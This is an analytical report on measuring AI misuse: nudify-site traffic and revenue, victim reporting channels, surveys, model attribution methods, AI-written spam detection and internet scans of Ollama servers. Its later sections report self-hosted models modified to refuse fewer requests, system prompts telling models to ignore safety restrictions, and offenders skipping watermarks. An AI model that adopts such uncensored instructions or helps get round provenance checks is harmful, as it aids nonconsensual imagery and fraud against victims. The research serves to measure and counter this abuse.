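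None of the totals is a number of people. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported Graphika's figure of 24 million unique visitors as 24 million people. But most services offer a few free images, which gives users a reason to try several sites, and each site counts them again.

If Similarweb's estimates are right, ISD's data put the number of different visitors to all 181 sites at between 9 million and 40.1 million a month. The low figure is the number of unique visitors to the largest site, and assumes that everyone who used a smaller site also used that one. The high figure assumes that nobody used more than one site. The number of people is probably lower than the number of visitors because many people use more than one device.

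Visitors may also leave without making an image. Some are journalists or researchers, and others have read about the site in the news. Puglielli and Craanen report that Google searches for one service rose after a British MP called in 2021 for it to be banned.

### From visitors to revenue

Lakatos and Mantzarlis also made what they believe is the first estimate of the sites' total turnover. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* reports it as about $36 million a year, excluding sales on Telegram. Thred describes the 18.5 million visitors as a six-month total, but a monthly average is much more plausible because ten sites alone had nearly 10 million visits a month.

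Outsiders can't see most sales, so an estimate based on traffic needs assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much they spend:

monthly revenue = monthly visitors × share who pay × average monthly payment

A turnover of $36 million a year is $3 million a month, or about 16 cents for each of 18.5 million visitors. ISD found that subscriptions usually cost between $9.99 and $19.99 a month. To reach $3 million, about 1.6% of visitors would have to pay at $10 each, or about 0.8% at $20. Neither share seems absurd, but a small change in the share changes the revenue a lot. At $10 each, the sites would earn $11 million a year if 0.5% of visitors paid and $44 million if 2% did.

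A few services publish their own figures. One claims to have paid $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for sending it customers. The commission is at most 40% of a sale, so if that's true, affiliates would have brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report by Patane, couldn't verify the claim, and a service trying to recruit affiliates has a reason to exaggerate.

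### Where the visitors come from

Similarweb also estimates how people reach a site. For the ten most popular sites on ISD's list, 52.5% of visits were direct, 25% came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. Among social platforms, YouTube sent the most visits, with 1.82 million in three months, followed by X with 1.3 million.

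Analytics programs count a visit as direct when someone types the address, but often also when the source is unknown, for instance when someone taps a link in a private message. The 3.6% for social media and the 247,800 visits that ISD attributes to Telegram are therefore best read as minimums.

Referral data may also include websites that never chose to promote a nudify service. Patane found advertising documents that spammers had placed on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. The spammers probably wanted to benefit from these sites' good standing with search engines. A link from a university's address could easily mislead an investigator who didn't open the page.

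The number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of customers. From April 2025 to February 2026, about 45,000 X accounts posted more than 74,000 messages promoting one service. Patane considers the accounts very likely automated or inauthentic, and the busiest ones got little or no response. In 2023, Lakatos counted over 32,100 referral links on Reddit and X by September, compared with 1,280 in all of 2022. Promotion increased greatly, but someone would have to track clicks on the links to find out whether it worked.

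### Hosting, sign-in and payment

Browsers have to be able to find a website, so it leaves technical traces that investigators can collect without using the service. ISD looked up who had registered each address, which servers it pointed to and which company had issued its security certificate. At least 104 of the 181 sites used Cloudflare, which delivers pages and protects sites from attacks. The registration records hid the owner in 144 cases.

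These traces show who delivers the pages but not necessarily where the image model runs. Cloudflare normally sits between visitors and the operator's own server, so outsiders see Cloudflare's address. Cloudflare may know more, which makes such companies useful to the police.

In the Indicator study, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found from source code that 62 of the 85 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery. They also found that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. A company may not know that it supports such a site, but it can withdraw its support once somebody tells it.

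ISD also tried to identify sites with the same operator. Its analysts hashed the sites' browser-tab icons and found at least 12 groups of sites with identical icons. Other groups shared an internet address or a contact email. A shared support email is fairly strong evidence of a common operator, since customers' complaints would go to the same place. Identical icons are weaker evidence because anyone can copy an icon. Ten sites shared an address at the hosting company Vercel, but unrelated customers of a hosting company often share addresses, so this alone proves little.

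Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) connected four large nudify sites through their web addresses and traced money to people behind them. When one operator owns several sites, closing one may only send its customers to another, and the number of sites is a poor measure of the number of businesses.

ISD's automatic search for payment options found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20. It looked for names, logos and bits of code, so a match doesn't prove that the company processes payments for the site. Some matches for Square might refer to the shape of a picture. When analysts followed the payment steps on 28 sites by hand, they found that card payments often went through a cryptocurrency intermediary, and that a Visa logo could hide this.

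Cryptocurrency payments can help investigators because many blockchains, the shared records of transactions, are public. ISD found explicit wallet addresses on 20 sites, and an investigator could look up payments to them. But several processors create a new address for every payment, so adding up the payments to one address would miss most sales.

ISD's researchers made no images with the services, partly because uploading pictures might help train the models, and Patane didn't test the services either. Their studies can therefore describe how the services do business but not how well they work. Patane also found web addresses that show search engine crawlers a harmless page but send human visitors to a nudify service. A survey that relied only on automatic checks would probably have missed these addresses.

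### What a list of nudify sites leaves out

Many people use nudify bots inside the messaging app Telegram without ever opening a website. ISD found at least 36 such bots in March 2026. In 2023, Lakatos counted at least a million users in 52 Telegram groups that people used to reach nudify services. We can't add these users to the number of website visitors, because the same person may use both and some group members never make an image.

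Phone apps have their own traffic. ISD reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. These figures are far larger than those for websites, but many of the downloads may have been for ordinary photo or video editing. By June 2026, ISD no longer found such apps when it searched either store for nudify terms, though the stores may still have carried general editors with the same capability.

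Traffic estimates can't measure how often people misuse a general-purpose tool, because they count visits regardless of what people asked for. ISD found over 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 to the start of April 2026 that asked the chatbot Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Similarweb would count the people who wrote those posts as visitors to X, along with everyone who was reading the news. ISD could count the requests because they were public, but most image editors keep requests private.

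Daffalla and colleagues (2026) audited 155 face-swap services, which put one person's face on another's body, and found that 70% complied with their test requests. That is about 108 services, three-fifths the size of ISD's list. ISD did include face-swap sites, but it searched for them using terms related to "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake", which can easily miss services advertised as harmless fun. The two counts can't be added because some services may be in both studies, but the overlap between such lists can help estimate how many sites they all miss.

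ISD describes 4chan users who follow guides, download open models and make the images on their own computers, which produces no visits to a nudify site. As with the market for criminal chatbots, a site's traffic can fall because customers have switched to a downloaded model. A drop in visits after a crackdown is therefore weak evidence that people are making fewer images.

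## What do victims' reports reveal, and who never reports?

Traffic estimates cover the customers of nudify services but not the people in the pictures. Some of these victims contact a helpline or the police, and several of the organizations that receive their reports publish yearly figures. A case enters these figures only if the victim finds out about it, reports it, and tells staff enough for them to connect it with AI.

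### From discovery to a published figure

Suppose a stranger sends a 15-year-old British boy a fake nude picture of himself and demands money. The boy knows the picture exists only because the blackmailer had to tell him about it to threaten him. He may pay, block the sender or confide in a friend, but none of these responses would be counted in any statistics.

He can also use Report Remove, a service for under-18s that IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. He doesn't have to give his name, and he can submit up to 50 images or videos at once. Since 2025, children have also been able to say whether they think a picture is fake. An IWF analyst then checks whether each file is illegal. If it is, IWF adds the file's hash to a list and tries to get any online copies removed.

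Children sent 1,894 reports to Report Remove in 2025, and analysts found criminal imagery in 1,175 of them, according to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) adds that children marked 397 of the reports as containing fake imagery, and 221 of those reports contained criminal material. The other 176 weren't necessarily mistaken, since a fake can humiliate a child without meeting the legal definition of abuse material.

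Neither 397 nor 221 is a count of AI-made pictures, because "faked" also covers ordinary photo editing and the figures rely on the child's own judgment. Analysts confirm that the imagery is illegal, but not whether AI was involved. Some children might also call a real picture fake because they are ashamed of having taken it.

In the first half of 2026, children reported suspected fakes 420 times, and 268 of these reports contained criminal imagery. Both numbers exceed those for all of 2025. The increase may partly reflect more children knowing about the service. Reports of all kinds rose by 66% in 2025, which the IWF partly attributes to publicity through schools and the police. The IWF doesn't give the total number of reports for the first half of 2026, so we can't tell whether suspected fakes make up a larger share than in 2025, when they were 21%.

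### What helplines and the police hear from adults

SWGfL, the charity behind StopNCII, runs the Revenge Porn Helpline for adults in the UK. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* lists 63 reports of shared synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58 in 2024. That is about 1.4% of the 4,390 people or cases that reached the staff directly. Mortimer doesn't believe this reflects the real extent of the problem. People often make such images to impress their peers, so the woman in the picture may never find out about it.

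The helpline's total is much larger because it includes 20,396 sessions with a chatbot that gives advice. Counting chatbot sessions can make long-term growth look far too steep. *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, an announcement by Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, describes a more than fortyfold rise in reported incidents, from 521 in 2015 to 22,264 in 2024. But the chatbot only started in 2022, and without it the helpline had about 4,200 contacts in 2024, roughly eight times as many as in 2015.

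Few of these cases reach the police. According to NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, 4% of helpline users also went to the police. In 2025, 320 clients (about 7% of direct contacts) told the helpline they had done so. Of those 320 clients, 244 described a bad experience, such as officers who did nothing or blamed them. People the police helped quickly had less reason to call a helpline, so this is not a fair measure of how the police treat victims in general.

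Police figures for 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent became a crime in England and Wales in February, and the police have introduced a new online reporting service. The National Police Chiefs' Council expects greater awareness and the new law to bring in more reports, so reports could rise even if people make no more fakes than before.

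### When a fraud complaint mentions AI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). People aged 60 or over filed at least 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered at least 39% of the AI-related losses.

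IC3 applies the label "AI Related" if the information in a complaint contains a reference to AI. This is a very different test from those of the British services:

| Channel | Who can report | Latest figure | What puts a case in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | 420 reports, January to June 2026 | The child believes that some of the imagery is fake |
| Revenge Porn Helpline | Adults in the UK | 63 reports, 2025 | The report concerns shared synthetic sexual images |
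| IC3 | Anyone, mainly victims in the US | 22,364 complaints, 2025 | The complaint refers to AI |

The FBI's figure leaves out victims who never suspected that AI was involved. Many others don't report the fraud, and AARP, an American organization for older people, says reported fraud losses are probably only a fraction of actual losses.

But losses to AI-enabled fraud could also be lower than the $893 million, because a complaint can mention AI even if the scammers used none. For example, a victim would naturally mention AI if a fake investment fund had promised profits from an "AI trading robot" that didn't exist.

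Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in reported losses linked to AI. Investment fraud victims overall lost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because scammers may not have used AI in many of the other cases.

AI-related investment complaints had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI might make these scams more effective, or people who lose more money may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

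The FBI lists a crime type for only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints, so readers can't tell what happened in the other 40%. It didn't label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so readers can't yet see a trend.

### What victims know that others don't

Victims can often say who is responsible. Of the women who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline about intimate images in 2025, 53% named a current or former partner and 12% named someone else they knew. Victims also report material that crawlers cannot reach, since about a fifth of the places where people had shared the images were private channels such as email, WhatsApp and direct messages. But most of these images were real, and only 63 cases were synthetic, which is too few to assume that AI fakes follow the same pattern.

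Children who use Report Remove sometimes attach their conversations with the blackmailer. IWF analysts can then see how the offender gained a boy's trust, when the threats began and how much money he demanded. In 2025, about a third of the reports with criminal imagery also showed signs of sexual extortion. IWF identifies extortion mainly from what the child writes, so a boy who submits a picture without mentioning the threats may not be counted as a victim of extortion.

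Boys appeared in 79% of the criminal images that children reported to Report Remove, while girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images that IWF assessed in 2025. Most Report Remove cases involve real pictures, so these percentages don't show that boys are the main victims of AI fakes. But searches of public websites won't find a fake that a blackmailer sends only to his victim, so they may miss many boys.

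The victim may also be the only person who knows that a realistic picture shows something that never happened. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF labels images as AI-generated if they contain obvious mistakes or if the victim says they are fake. Victims can be wrong about this. A woman who finds a hidden-camera picture of herself might reasonably assume it is a deepfake, since she never posed for it. Seven per cent of the women who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline said someone had taken intimate pictures of them without their knowledge or consent.

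Victims rarely know which program the offender used. A classmate might admit to using a certain app, but an anonymous blackmailer has no reason to explain his methods. None of the figures in the table separates open-weight models from hosted services, so they don't measure how much of the harm comes from local use.

### What surveys find

A survey can reach people who never reported anything. Thorn, an American child protection group, surveyed 1,003 minors aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The minors belonged to panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and a parent or caregiver had to agree. Thorn weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race and region.

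Only the 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 answered questions about deepfake nudes. Thorn defined these as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person made with technology, and asked the teenagers whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Four per cent, or about 26 teenagers, said yes, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

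In Thorn's 2024 survey, the corresponding figure for teenagers was 6%. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) used a separate sample of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, so the two-point difference is weak evidence of a decline.

A few careless answers can also distort surveys of rare experiences. If 2% of teenagers had been targeted and another 2% ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the survey would report 4%, twice the true rate. Thorn used attention checks and removed suspected bots, which should reduce this error. Surveys can also undercount victims, because some are too ashamed to admit what happened and others don't know it happened.

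Survey results also depend on whether young people are asked about themselves or their peers. In 2023, Thorn asked 1,040 minors about their peers. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* reports that 11% believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. In 2025, only 2% of teenagers said they had made deepfake nudes themselves. Both groups could be answering honestly, since a whole class may know about one boy who did it, or may have heard a false rumour about him.

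The largest published estimate comes from a study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL. UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF USA describes the source as a survey, so the 1.2 million must be a population estimate based on a much smaller sample, not a count of children who came forward.

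UNICEF also says that the rate was one in 25 children in some of the countries. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reports this as one in 25 children overall, which overstates the result if the other countries had lower rates. The figure equals Thorn's 4%, but UNICEF's covers one year and Thorn's covers a teenager's life so far, so new cases would be much more frequent in the countries with UNICEF's highest rates.

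### The gap between surveys and complaints

The United States has roughly 20 million teenagers aged 13 to 17, so Thorn's 4% would mean about 800,000 victims. IC3 received only 355 AI-related complaints from people aged 17 or under in 2025. These figures don't show that only one victim in 2,000 reports the crime, because some of the fakes date from earlier years and some of the 355 complaints had nothing to do with sexual images. Teenagers may also have told a school, a platform or another service.

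Still, these differences can't easily explain such a large gap. Even if the survey's estimate were ten times too high and only a quarter of the remaining cases happened in 2025, there would be 20,000 victims, and 355 complaints would cover less than 2% of them. The FBI's data are therefore nearly useless for estimating how many teenagers have been victims of deepfakes.

We can't tell from the gap why victims didn't report to the FBI. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* found that 62% of teenagers who hadn't been targeted said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of actual victims had done so. The survey included few victims, but the difference suggests that people are bad at predicting how they would react.

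In its 2025 survey, Thorn asked minors why they kept silent about unwanted and other online sexual interactions in general. One in five minors who had experienced one told nobody. Of these, 45% were embarrassed and afraid of being judged, 32% feared trouble with their families and 13% worried about the police getting involved. These percentages are rough because fewer than 100 children answered the question. The fear of being judged has some basis, since about a third of all the minors surveyed put most or all of the blame for a leaked nude on the person in the picture.

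### People who cannot report

Helplines and surveys can't find victims who don't know about the images. This may be common among people whose pictures offenders use to make a LoRA. An adult who was abused as a child may not know that strangers share a model of her and use it to make new images.

Small children can't describe what happened or fill in a form, so an adult has to find the images. Thorn didn't ask children under 13 about deepfakes, and most users of Report Remove are boys aged 14 to 17. Victims who have died can't report either, so if a teenager takes his own life after a blackmailer threatens him with a fake, the case may come to light only if his family or the police search his phone.

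Some misuse, such as creating abuse images of a child who never existed, has no individual victim. Global Issues quotes a UNICEF representative as saying that such images still normalise abuse and make it harder for police to find children who need help. Attempted fraud can also leave no one with a loss to report. If a scammer sends 10,000 AI-written messages and two people pay, the other 9,998 may just delete the message.

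### Incident databases follow the news

Public incident databases can include cases that no victim reported. The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one numbered incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Both rely mostly on press reports, so their coverage depends heavily on what journalists find newsworthy. A fake nude of a famous singer may lead to hundreds of articles, while the family of a schoolgirl targeted in the same way may try to keep her case out of the news.

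The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* is a single entry about ISD's report on nudify services, which covered 181 sites. One fake picture at one school could also have its own entry.

The entry's summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, also contains a doubtful number. It says YouTube and X directed over 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. ISD attributed only about 3.1 million visits to those two platforms over three months, for the ten most popular sites. All social media together accounted for about 5.8 million visits to these sites. The summary, or a news article it used, seems to attribute the visits from all social media to two platforms and to count visits as users. Researchers can use such a database to find cases, but they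 should take the numbers from the original reports.

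## How can an outsider tell that AI was used, and which model?

Identifying which AI model made a suspicious picture or email is much harder than showing that AI made it. To show that a picture is AI-made, an investigator needs something that separates generated pictures from photographs, but naming the model requires ruling out every other model, and Civitai alone listed more than 230,000 models and add-ons in January 2025.

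### Labels that come with a picture

In IWF's 2024 forum study, metadata identified the main model for only about 11% of the images. According to IWF, metadata can also list the software and any LoRAs. It can therefore be more specific than any other evidence in the file, but people or websites often remove it. Anyone can also edit it, although an offender with something to hide would more likely delete it than invent a false model name.

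A watermark is a small, often invisible signal in the picture itself. Mai and colleagues explain that police could use one to find out how a suspect got a picture. If a picture on his computer has a certain model's watermark, and other clues suggest that he used that model, he probably made the picture rather than downloaded it.

The operator of a hosted service can add a watermark to every picture before the customer receives it. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open-weight model locally can skip this step, and can also remove labelling built into the weights. Studies disagree about whether further training removes such built-in watermarks. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real. Counting watermarked pictures would also overstate the importance of hosted services, because local users can avoid the watermark.

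### When an analyst knows the child

People can sometimes spot an AI-made picture by its mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, but newer models make fewer mistakes. IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that its experts can often recognise some AI images only because they know the victims. The experts know what happened to these children, so they can tell when a picture shows something that didn't happen.

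This works only for children the analysts already know, so it doesn't help with new victims or children who never existed. Analysts could also mistake a real photograph of a known victim for an AI-made one, because the abuser may have taken pictures that no hotline has seen. Nobody may then look for the child, whereas treating an AI-made picture as real wastes police time.

Knowing who the victim is doesn't reveal which model the offender used. If investigators have already found a LoRA trained on photographs of the child, it is the obvious candidate, but another offender could have trained a different LoRA on the same photographs.

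### Traces of the generator

Image models also leave statistical traces that people can't see. *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a classifier trained on nearly half a million AI-generated images. It also has a category for real photographs, so it predicts both whether an image is AI-made and which generator made it. The paper also examines images edited with a second AI tool, for example to replace one part or sharpen the texture. Such an image can correctly be attributed to two models.

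*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) compared about 150,000 images that 22 models made from the same 280 prompts. Software converted each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. Images from the same model formed clusters, so the researchers could identify an image's model with high accuracy by finding the nearest cluster centre.

Identifying the model is much easier on a leaderboard, where people vote on anonymous images, than on a forum, because everyone knows which models are competing. This method picks the model with the nearest centre, so it would attribute an image from a 23rd model to one of the 22. Lin and colleagues' classifier for criminal chatbots had the same weakness.

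An investigator who has a copy of the suspected model can test a single picture more directly. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then expands. The investigator runs the suspicious picture through the model's autoencoder, which compresses the picture and then expands it with the same decoder. The investigator then measures how much the picture has changed. A picture that came from this decoder should change very little.

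*AEDR* (2025) does this twice in a row and compares the changes:

ratio = change in the first round ÷ change in the second round

In an invented example, one of the model's own pictures might change by 0.010 in the first round and 0.009 in the second, a ratio of about 1.1. A photograph might change by 0.040 and then 0.010, a ratio of 4, because the first round has already turned it into something the decoder can easily produce. The ratio is more useful than the first change alone because a plain blue sky is easy to compress whatever its source. AEDR also adjusts for how uniform the picture is.

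*Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) adapts the idea to models that generate a picture piece by piece. The researchers train an inverse of the decoder once for each model and can then reuse it on any number of pictures. They compared each model's pictures with three collections of natural images and five collections from other generators, and correctly identified around 100% of the model's own pictures. For most models, a check took less than 10 milliseconds.

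This kind of test is easier when a model's weights are open, because any investigator can download the autoencoder. If the model is closed, only the developer may be able to run the test. A match may show that a picture came from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, but not which of the family's thousands of add-ons the offender used, because an add-on such as a LoRA normally leaves the autoencoder unchanged.

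Identifying the model is harder when investigators have never seen it, as with an offender's private LoRA. Fei, Dai and colleagues note in *One for All* that most methods can recognise known models and reject unknown ones, but can't confirm that a picture came from a particular new model. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) criticises existing methods for needing access to the generator.

### Asking a suspected service for pictures

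An outsider who can use a service doesn't have to rely on a single picture. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, by Ha, Ding and colleagues, describes a method that uses a service's outputs to find out whether its model is a fine-tuned version of another. The method doesn't trace individual pictures.

The researchers give detailed prompts to the suspected model and compare its pictures with those from a set of base models. A program extracts visual features from each picture, and the researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the distributions of these features differ. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as the differences increase.

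Suppose the only feature is whether a picture is bright or dark. A base model produces 70% bright pictures, the suspected model 68% and an unrelated model 40%. The divergence from the base model is about 0.0003 for the suspected model and 0.067 for the unrelated one, roughly 200 times as large. An outsider then uses a statistical test to decide whether the suspected model is close enough to be a descendant of the base model or whether its developer probably trained it from scratch.

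Ha and colleagues tested seven widely used diffusion models and many fine-tuned versions of them. They report high accuracy in identifying the base model behind a fine-tuned version, even after the images had been processed or the model's weights slightly changed. They also traced models from popular online platforms. The paper's code and data (2025) include 3,000 images from each base model, among them SDXL and FLUX. An investigator with only one picture from a forum could not use this method, because it compares distributions of images.

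Fine-tuning can change a model's style and colours so much that visual comparisons fail. *CSF* (Lee, Koo and Kwak, 2026) therefore compares what models draw in response to unusual prompts that leave a detail unspecified. For instance, if a prompt asks for an animal playing a harp under water, one family of models might usually draw an octopus and another a fish. A fine-tuned model may still draw its family's usual animal, even if its pictures look quite different.

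Model families aren't always easy to separate. In one comparison in *CSF*, a LoRA for Flux clearly matched its base model, scoring 0.857 against Flux and 0.143 against each of five other base models. Stable Diffusion 1.2 was harder to place, scoring 0.571 against version 1.5 and 0.429 against SDXL, which belongs to another family. Version 1.2 is also older than 1.5, so a high score can show that two models are related without showing which came first.

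*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers an operator whose service makes illegal pictures and who blames the base model. The paper's test is meant to show whether the operator has added a LoRA to that model. If someone adds noise to a picture, the base model and an adapted model remove it in slightly different directions. Outsiders can't see these directions inside a service, so the test uses only the pictures the service returns.

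Investigators could try to do all this with harmless prompts, which matters when the suspected service makes CSAM. But a nudify service may accept only photographs, and they can't send prompts to a model running on a stranger's home computer.

### Half of all detected spam

A short text contains far fewer traces of AI use than a picture does. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined scam messages that people had shared on Reddit. Scams that try to get a reply, such as messages apparently sent to a wrong number, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT became widely available. The researchers say they can't distinguish human-written messages from AI-written ones, so the timing is only a reason to suspect that scammers used AI.

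*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured detectors' false alarms. The researchers worked with the security company Barracuda, which supplied hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could count it as a mistake whenever a detector labelled one as AI-written.

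They tested three detectors on these emails and on others they had generated with language models. All three showed a steady rise in AI use after November 2022. According to the most precise detector, by April 2025 AI was used in at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks someone senior, such as a finance director, to transfer money.

The detector is well calibrated for emails from 2022 but may be less so for emails from 2025. If people have picked up phrases from chatbots or now write more formally, it could flag more human-written emails than it used to. The researchers also found that attackers used AI to polish their English, so some of the flagged emails may be human drafts that a model corrected.

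Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) has a misleading title, because the study found that 51% of the spam Barracuda had already caught was AI-generated. If AI-written spam gets past filters more easily, its share of the spam that reaches inboxes could be higher. The 51% is also a share of emails, not of spammers. Attackers used AI to produce many versions of the same message, so a small number of attackers could account for much of the total.

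### Why a good detector can still be wrong

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails and AI wrote 2% of them. A detector finds 90% of the AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI-written emails and 980 of the 98,000 human-written ones, so only about 65% of its flags are right.

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how common AI-written emails are:

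| Share written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 14% | 12,600 | 860 | 94% |
| 51% | 45,900 | 490 | 99% |

A researcher who knows the error rates can still estimate the total accurately, even if many individual flags are wrong:

estimated share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the first row, the detector flags 2.78% of all emails. The estimate is (0.0278 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

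The estimate depends on the false alarm rate staying the same. If the rate has risen to 2% without the researcher noticing, the detector flags 3.76% of the emails and the estimate becomes 3.1%, about 50% too high. When AI writes 51% of the emails, the same mistake raises the estimate only to about 51.5%. A modest change in how people write therefore couldn't explain Hao and colleagues' result for spam. It would matter more for their 14% figure, and much more when someone is accused of using AI to write a particular email because a detector flagged it.

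### From "a language model" to "Llama 3"

None of this shows which model wrote the emails. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether one language model is derived from another if the investigator can send prompts to both. The researchers give both models the same prompts and count how often the outputs match. They also count matches with unrelated control models, because any two language models will sometimes give the same answer.

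For example, a suspected model might match Llama 3 on 60% of prompts. This would be strong evidence if no control model matched the suspected model on more than 35%, but weak evidence if one of them reached 58%. A fixed threshold wouldn't work, since heavy fine-tuning lowers the number of matches. The choice of controls also matters, because if the suspected model and Llama 3 had a common ancestor that wasn't among the controls, Llama 3 could look like the parent when it was a sibling.

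Investigators of influence operations usually have only the published texts. The security company Recorded Future has followed CopyCop, a network of fake news websites probably run from Russia. The company's report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* explains how the network used language models to add a political slant when rewriting articles from real news outlets. In a later report, Recorded Future (2024) describes more than 1,000 invented author profiles on 120 new websites. It also found AI-generated text in headlines, including numbered "Special Report" labels.

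The text in the headlines is good evidence that CopyCop used a language model. The numbered labels are weaker evidence, because an ordinary program could have inserted them. Neither identifies the model, since many models could have produced similar text.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies two self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b that CopyCop was "likely" using. Both were uncensored, meaning that someone had modified them to refuse fewer requests.

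"Likely" seems the right word, because the style of the articles could at best suggest the Llama 3 family, and many people have published modified versions of Llama 3. To name two of them, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a model's name left in an article or on a server. If CopyCop had used a closed model, the provider could have checked the finding by searching its logs for the articles, but a self-hosted model leaves no logs with a provider. Knowing the model also does little to identify the people behind the network, because anyone can download Llama 3.

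### When several models could be responsible

Investigators can be fairly sure that AI made a picture even if they don't know which model did. If they test a picture against 1,000 models, and the test wrongly matches only 1% of the models that didn't make it, they should expect about ten wrong matches. If all ten are image generators, the errors wouldn't change the conclusion that AI made the picture, but they could lead investigators to blame the wrong developer.

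Even a complete record of how someone made a picture may not show which model was responsible. Mai and colleagues describe an offender who combines a general image-editing model with a LoRA of a particular person. Each file on its own may be unable to make a sexual picture of that person. They cite a proposal that legal liability for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether the fine-tuning added a harmful ability the base model lacked. One way to test this is to run the base model with and without the LoRA and compare the pictures, but doing so would usually be a crime in cases involving CSAM.

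How precise the answer must be depends on who needs it. A regulator deciding which open-weight models deserve most attention may only need to know that many abuse images come from one model family. A court trying someone for making a picture needs evidence that connects him to that picture, and a copy of the same popular model on his computer proves very little.

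## When does private use on a person's own machine come to light?

Every method for identifying a model needs something to examine, such as a picture, an email or a service that answers prompts. Someone who downloads a model, runs it offline and never shows anyone the results provides none of these, and leaves no forum post, purchase, website visit or complaint for outsiders to find. At most, outsiders can see that the model's download count on a hub has risen by one.

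Nobody knows how common private misuse is. Outsiders usually learn of it only if the user leaves his machine open to the internet or uses the model to attack other people's computers, or if the police seize the machine.

### Scanning the internet for model servers

Many people run language models at home with free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp. These programs can act as servers that receive prompts from other programs and send back answers. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to anyone on the internet.

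Outsiders can find open servers by scanning. A scanner sends a short request to billions of internet addresses, using the port (a numbered entrance to a machine) that Ollama normally uses. Most addresses don't answer. If one answers like an Ollama server, the scanner records the address, the time and any details the server returns. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a scanner of this kind, run by a company that maps devices across the internet.

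SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, worked with Censys to collect scans over 293 days for *Silent Brothers*. The scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts, or machines that answered at an internet address, in 130 countries.

Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations, or about 240 per host, which would fit roughly one scan a day. In that case, about 25,000 hosts were open on an average day:

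7,230,000 observations ÷ 293 days ≈ 24,700 a day

UpGuard (2025), another security company, gave a similar figure of about 20,000 open Ollama servers. Even as a running total, 175,108 may be too high, because home internet addresses often change and one computer could then count as several hosts.

The scans showed which models a host had installed and what those models could do. For example, 22% of hosts could interpret images and 48% could call other software. Some hosts also revealed their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. At least 201 hosts used standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore the model's safety restrictions.

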